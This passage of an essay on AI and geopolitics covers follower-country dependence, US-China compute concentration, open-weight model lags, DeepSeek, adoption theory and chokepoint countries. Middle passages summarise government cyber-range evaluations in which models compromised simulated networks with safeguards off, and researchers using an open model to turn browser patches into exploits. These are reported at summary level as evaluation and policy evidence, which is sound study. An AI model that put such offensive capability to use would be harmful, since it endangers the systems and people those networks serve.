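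Part of their reasoning is that a follower country that buys AI stays dependent on its supplier, whereas one that bought a steel mill in 1970 owned the mill. A country that uses a frontier model sends each query to a data centre that a foreign company runs and a foreign government can regulate, and it cannot stockpile answers. Building data centres at home only partly reduces this dependence, because the chips still come from supply chains under American control and need replacing, and a local copy of a model soon falls behind without updates from its developer. They also describe a feedback loop in which more compute produces better models, which bring in more users and revenue, which pay for more compute. They cite Europe's failure to profit much from the internet as a milder version of this.

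They describe three challenges for these countries:

- Washington or Beijing can restrict their access to frontier AI.
- They will suffer job losses, cybercrime and other disruption whether or not they share in the benefits.
- They have little leverage over how the technology develops.

They cite a recent precedent for the first. In December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in a dispute over food safety standards.

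Some of these claims are better supported than others. Winter-Levy and Leicht write that the two leading countries command 90 percent of global computing power, which matches the 2025 dataset, but Epoch AI's newer count gives about 82 percent. American companies own some of the remainder, so the lower figure may not mean that other countries are much more independent. The claim about stockpiling is true of closed models but not of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and keep. Winter-Levy and Leicht concede that a cut-off would do limited damage today, because few hospitals, power grids or armies depend on frontier AI. They are warning about a later stage, when countries have built it into essential services and switching suppliers could take months or years.

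In *The Two Empires of AI*, Tugendhat and Ahlberg define sovereignty more strictly, as the ability to design, train, run and secure foundational AI systems. A country full of successful AI applications could still lack it. This is a demanding standard. Many countries have capable air forces without making their own jet engines, although an engine supplier, unlike an AI provider, usually cannot switch off its product overnight.

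### Estimates for richer and poorer countries

Some countries below the middle powers may have trouble using AI at all. *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025), an IMF working paper by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues, uses a multi-sector model of the world economy that includes three differences between countries: how much of their work AI can affect, how ready their infrastructure, workforce and institutions are, and whether they can get the necessary data and technology. The growth effect in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Better preparation and access narrow the gap but are unlikely to close it, partly because poorer countries have fewer of the office jobs that AI can most easily help with.

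This divergence is much milder than it would be under the runaway growth Davidson considers. Poor countries still gain, but less than rich ones. The result depends on treating AI as a boost to productivity in existing industries. If AI instead did most of the work and improved itself, we could learn little from this kind of model about who would end up ahead.

*The Next Great Divergence* (2025), a United Nations Development Programme report on Asia and the Pacific, gathers evidence on people, economies and governance instead of running a single global model. It estimates that AI could add around two percentage points to the region's annual growth. But about a quarter of the region's people are offline, while China, Singapore and South Korea are investing heavily. The report warns that AI could undo decades of narrowing gaps between countries, though it presents this as a risk that policy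 can reduce. This matters for Zakaria's thesis because the region that did most to produce the rise of the rest contains both likely winners and likely losers.

### Two AI empires, and what could undo them

Ferguson took the dependence argument further in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of October 2026, written with Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They argue that the United States and China have built a new kind of empire that extends to knowledge. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) summarises their comparison with silver in Habsburg Spain and oil in the American century. Whoever controls frontier models gains leverage over science, industry and culture elsewhere.

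Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a partial Chinese translation, explains why AI power is concentrating. For decades software cost almost nothing to copy, so scarcity hardly mattered. Frontier AI needs energy, minerals, advanced chips and enormous amounts of capital, and a few American and Chinese firms control the resulting systems. Governments may provide public services with models they cannot inspect, and start-ups may build products on interfaces whose owners can raise the price or withdraw access overnight. Poorer countries supply minerals and cheap labour, including Kenyan and Filipino workers who label training data for a few dollars an hour.

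The essay gives stronger evidence of dependence than of empire. It defines an empire as having a centre that commands and a periphery that obeys without having clearly consented. A French company that rents an American model has chosen to do so and may switch to another next year. This is close to Zakaria's later distinction between power and influence. The United States and China clearly hold the resources, but a threat to withdraw AI counts as influence only if it works. The reported British case concerned a deal that had not yet taken effect, so it is a weaker test than cutting off a service people already rely on.

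Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt do not expect the two empires to be secure. They argue that empires more often exhaust themselves than fall to an invader. After 1945 Britain sold imperial assets to pay its war debts and build a welfare state. Ferguson and his co-authors propose a trilemma in which a great power can have any two of technological leadership, global commitments and generous welfare, but seldom all three. In 2024 the American government spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. China relies on state banks and debt for its own AI programme. They suggest that the race may be decided by who can afford it. Ferguson's June paper mentions up to $9 trillion of capital spending over five years.

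The economist Andrew Watt objects that they confuse money with real resources. A state that borrows in a currency it issues does not face the same burden as one that owes foreign currency, as Britain partly did. He regards American public debt and Chinese local-government debt as matters for prudent policy, not crushing burdens. Watt seems right about the debt figures. Applying them to the United States is also a problem because companies are paying for most of the build-out there. Spending on AI already consumes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, and if revenue disappoints, their shareholders may stop the spending well before the Treasury has to. If AI greatly accelerates growth, public debt becomes easier to carry. The warning about overstretch is therefore most persuasive if AI proves expensive and only moderately useful.

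### Whether a lead of months matters

The essay's one historical case that bears on short leads is HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship Britain launched in 1906. It was so superior that it made existing fleets obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany could then compete from closer to a fresh start, and Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914. If rivals can copy a leader's breakthrough, it can erase the leader's accumulated advantage.

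Recent evidence from cyber security suggests that a model only a few months behind can still lack an important ability. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it. Until April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. A state whose best model was eight months old would have lacked this ability.

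The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them more starting access than the institute intended. OpenAI's usual safeguards were also off. A well-run bank or military network would have people watching for intruders, and the results do not show how the models would fare against them.

A short lead in hacking could have lasting effects if the leader used the time to steal designs or set up hidden access to a rival's systems. Defenders with the same model could use that time to find and repair their own weaknesses. Winter-Levy and Leicht leave open whether small gaps in performance will be decisive, and the evidence so far does not settle the question. A lead of months probably matters a great deal in a few fields, such as cyber operations, and much less in ordinary industry, where companies take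 years to change how they work.

### Who controls the capability

A national lead in AI helps a government only if the government can direct it. In 2026 the strongest models were often unreleased. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that in October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Outsiders could read the proofs but not use the model. An American executive order signed in June asked some developers to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release, but the review was voluntary.

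The most direct test of who is in charge came earlier that year, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow unrestricted use of its model Claude for any lawful military purpose, as Tsiphorah Fried recounts for the Hudson Institute. Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards. Segal says the dispute was over surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for firms it suspected of ties to foreign adversaries. The American military was using Claude to support operations in Iran at the time.

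Each side had less control than its position suggested. Anthropic could refuse the government but could not stop it from trying to ruin the company's reputation with other customers. The government punished Anthropic but gave most agencies six months to replace Claude, which suggests that some had come to depend on it. The punishment also had no obvious effect on the company's growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, the quarter of the order. The government could at least turn to OpenAI or Google, and its position would have been weaker if Anthropic had been the only company with a frontier model.

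Segal contrasts the United States sharply with China, where the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it, even when their interests differ. In the United States, private investment in AI in 2024 was more than thirty times the roughly $3.3 billion that the federal government put into nondefence AI research in fiscal 2025. American firms could also act against weaker states on their own, for instance by cutting off access to models during a tax dispute. A country outside the two leaders that relies on American AI therefore depends on both the US government and a handful of companies, and the two may want different things.

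## The evidence that AI power is still spreading

How widely AI power spreads depends partly on how good open-weight models are, because nobody can take a model away from a country that has already downloaded it. These models looked much weaker than the best ones until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1.

### What DeepSeek changed

R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first version of its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek had already come close to OpenAI's performance in December 2024 with a more ordinary model, V3. It scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, on a composite of four benchmarks by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. By the same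 firm's scoring, open-weight models had taken more than a year to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Supporters of American export controls hoped to keep Chinese companies a couple of years behind. After DeepSeek released R1, it was hard to believe that a follower needed as much money or as many good chips as the leader. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that the Chinese and American governments produced DeepSeek by accident. He says Beijing's curbs on computerised trading left DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, with chips it had little use for, while American visa policy kept top graduates in China, where DeepSeek could hire them. He adds that the export controls forced DeepSeek to economise.

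Within months, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others had built on DeepSeek's methods and released competitive models of their own, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Their releases make it less likely that DeepSeek caught up by luck.

Chinese labs also save money through distillation, which is training a model on a rival model's answers. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in the Council's *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It* that distillation spares Chinese labs the cost of the experts American labs pay to teach their models. Distillation is much less useful for overtaking a rival than for catching up, and American labs are trying to block it.

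### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index and measures how long the best open-weight models take to reach a level that closed models have reached. The average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. The UK AI Security Institute looked only at cyber skills and found a lag of four to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) presents this finding as a narrowing.

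| What the test covers | Source | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | about 4 months |
| Cyber skills | UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber skills | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

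Only the first two rows use the same measure, so the table does not show the gap doubling in a year. The true gap is probably larger than four months, though. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions without meaning to, so the private results deserve more weight. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. All of these comparisons leave out the stronger models that American labs have built but not released.

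So the gap has probably widened somewhat since early 2025, but it is still well under a year. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month lag means the follower's models handle tasks about half as long as the leader's, and a ten-month lag means about a seventh as long. That is a serious handicap at the frontier of research, but it matters less to a hospital that wants to summarise patient notes.

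Catching up also takes surprisingly little computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which was less than six months older. Moonshot used less than a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5, although the compute figure for GPT-5 is a rough guess.

### Running a model still takes chips

*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled a much larger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to publish the model's parameters the following week so that companies with spare chips could run it themselves.

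Publishing a model's parameters lets others run it when its developer has too few chips to serve them, but it doesn't solve a shortage of chips in the country that wants to use it. A government with a free model and few data centres could perhaps run it for a ministry, but not for a whole economy. If AI agents come to do much of the world's work, a country with ten times as many chips as another can run roughly ten times as many agents. This is the best reason to think that open weights will not cancel out the American lead in compute. Smaller models reduce the problem. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models released no more than a year earlier.

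Open weights do protect users from being cut off, which became a more practical concern in June 2026. After the US government objected to foreigners using Anthropic's Mythos model, the company switched it off for everybody, as Mallaby recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*.

Open-weight models also empower people whom no government wants to empower. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. Mallaby thinks the United States should offer China looser chip controls in return for joint limits on the most dangerous open-weight models. Under that bargain, the two governments would decide which models everyone else could download. Companies could also restrict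 access for commercial reasons. Graylin notes that Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba have already closed some or all of their models.

For now, most people still use American models. In *AI's Economic Winners*, Rebecca Patterson, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a RAND study of web traffic. R1 raised the Chinese share of visits to AI models by ten percentage points in two months, to 13 percent, but by August 2025 the share had fallen to about 6 percent and the American share was 93 percent. These figures understate Chinese influence because they exclude anyone who runs a Chinese model on their own servers, which is the main attraction of an open-weight model. Patterson also cites newer data from OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, showing that cheap open models, many of them Chinese, are quickly gaining users.

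### Ding's theory of adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that who has the best AI model is a poor guide to which countries will end up powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the biggest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are used in almost every industry. Firms take decades to reorganise around these technologies, and the country that adopts them most widely gains the most, whether or not it invented them. This challenges the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits while its monopoly lasts.

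Wide adoption depends on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the education, training and common standards that let many ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant laboratories, work with a technology.

One of Ding's historical cases compares the United States with Germany between about 1870 and 1914. The United States became the leading economy, even though Germany was ahead in much of the era's science and its chemical companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. This is evidence against the view that countries take the economic lead by dominating new industries. Ding attributes much of the American lead to machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that one part could replace another without hand-fitting. American manufacturers used them to make guns, then sewing machines and bicycles, and eventually cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and industry settled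 on standard screw threads, so methods that worked in one factory could spread to others. By 1914 the average American produced more than the average Briton or German.

The United States also had a huge home market, cheap land and plenty of coal and iron, and a single comparison cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of engineering schools. Ding's later case, Japan in the 1980s, offers a little more evidence. Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but the United States used computers more widely and stayed ahead.

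Ding's theory counts against the view that a lead in invention decides which country becomes dominant, but it does not imply that power will spread. In his example, wide adoption helped to create the dominant power of the twentieth century, so adoption can also concentrate power if one large country does it much better than the others.

### Adoption so far

If the theory holds for AI, the country that leads in AI models won't necessarily lead in AI use, and so far it doesn't. Patterson cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3 percent of people used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked near the top for use, and the United States came 24th. Both small countries had invested in fast internet and taught digital skills, much as Ding would recommend. But rich countries generally used AI more than poor ones, so the ranking is hardly evidence of a new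 rise of the rest.

Business surveys show that most AI use is still shallow. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and among computing and publishing firms more than 60 percent do. A European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025 found that about seven in ten used AI at least occasionally, but only 7 percent used it significantly. The two surveys define use differently and cover different mixes of firms, so they do not show that Europe is ahead. Within Europe, Danish businesses are eight times as likely to use AI as Romanian ones.

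China's adoption of AI is harder to assess. Its "AI Plus" plan sets targets of 70 and then 90 percent adoption, but targets don't show how much factories actually use AI. The evidence on machinery is better. China leads the world in installing industrial robots, and some of its factories run around the clock without workers, according to Kahl and Mitre in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Industrial robots may add more to national output than widespread casual use of chatbots, but surveys that count users don't measure that difference.

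It is also unclear how much adoption has raised productivity anywhere. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought in March 2026 that the effects of generative AI had not really begun to show in American data. Forecasts vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Anthropic estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, which compounds to almost 20 percent over a decade. The measures differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. If Acemoglu is right, AI will do little to shift the balance of power in either direction. His estimate is probably too low, because it predates AI agents that can work alone for many hours.

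### From invention to national power

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND divide the American contest with China into five races. Four are to invent the most capable AI, to bring it into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to put it to work across the economy, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards that the rest of the world uses. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should try to avoid. They think America leads narrowly in invention but is in a weaker position elsewhere. The Pentagon buys slowly and often lacks early access to the latest models, whereas Beijing can push commercial technology into military use. Mitre returned to this problem in *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (December 2026).

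Mallaby's version concerns work inside organisations. He suggests that an AI assistant might double a programmer's output while the company gets only about 10 percent more done, because managers and lawyers still approve the work at the old speed. For example, if programming takes a fifth of the time needed to launch a product, doubling its speed cuts the total by a tenth, and even instant programming would cut it by only a fifth. To gain more, the company has to redesign the rest of the process.

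People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that a sufficiently capable AI would do the redesigning. Mallaby calls this the "singularity delusion". He expects disputes over liability and customer data to slow adoption however capable the model is, and points out that a country must still build the data centres and power stations to run it. His argument is persuasive for banks and law firms but less so for AI research, where a handful of companies control the whole process and have a strong incentive to remove the bottlenecks. A lead in AI research could keep growing even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly.

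Patterson thinks the United States is narrowly ahead in building AI but doubts that it is ahead in using it. Both judgements could change. Around 37 percent of top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations, against 32 percent for American ones, and China generates twice as much electricity as the United States. Mallaby estimates that American companies still spend four or five times as much on AI infrastructure as Chinese companies do.

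None of this shows power passing to many countries. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Kahl argues that the most likely result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would lead in the most advanced services, and Chinese companies in cheap models and in AI for machines and factories. He thought Washington's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China made this more likely. Asked whether AI will concentrate power in the United States and China despite the expected shift to a world of many powers, Mallaby agreed that it will. The argument that invention is not enough is therefore a good reply to those who expect one country to dominate, but not to those who expect two.

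### What the chokepoint countries can demand

Other countries' best hope may be that neither leader can build AI without them. Taiwan's TSMC makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines. Japan produces about 90 percent of two groups of chemicals that chipmakers need. Samsung and SK Hynix have earned so much from memory chips that the South Korean government is discussing how to share the windfall, perhaps through a national wealth fund.

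The Gulf states offer cheap energy, land and capital. Saudi Arabia alone has announced a $100 billion AI programme. Qatar supplies helium for chipmaking, and Iran's attempt to close the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 disrupted the AI supply chain as well as the oil trade.

These positions bring in a great deal of money but have been less useful for resisting Washington. The Dutch government did not want to join the Biden administration's controls on chip technology for China, but it gave way. Mallaby thinks ASML will always obey the American government because so much of its business is in the United States. TSMC agreed to invest $165 billion in Arizona, which reduces American dependence on Taiwan, and Mallaby doubts Taiwan would have agreed to this if it really had a chokehold on the United States.

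The chokepoint countries' threats would also take longer to do damage. If ASML stopped shipping machines, existing chip factories would go on producing for a while and existing data centres for years. If American companies switched off their models and cloud services, European businesses would suffer the same day. Mallaby describes a fictional scenario in which Washington uses this threat to demand a controlling stake in ASML, and Europe hands it over. The scenario leaves out how much the United States would lose by wrecking its largest allies' economies, but it is right that the United States could hold out longer than Europe.

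A chokepoint also gives other countries a reason to find a way around it. Patterson expects the countries that hold one to do well in the short term but is unsure about the long term. Working around a chokepoint takes time. She reports that even after TSMC's investment, the United States will have only about 28 percent of leading-edge chipmaking in 2032. Until then, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea can bargain for access to chips and models. Mallaby advises Europeans to do that rather than pursue complete independence, which even the United States does not have.

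China is the exception. It dominates the mining and processing of rare earths, which American technology companies need, and Patterson thinks it has learned how powerful its export controls are. Unlike the Netherlands, it also has its own frontier labs and a large home market, so it can threaten to restrict exports without fearing that an American company will shut down its economy. In Zakaria's terms, the ability to refuse the United States has spread furthest to the country that was already its main rival. Most other countries with a place in the AI supply chain can use it to get better terms from Washington, but they still can't safely refuse American demands.
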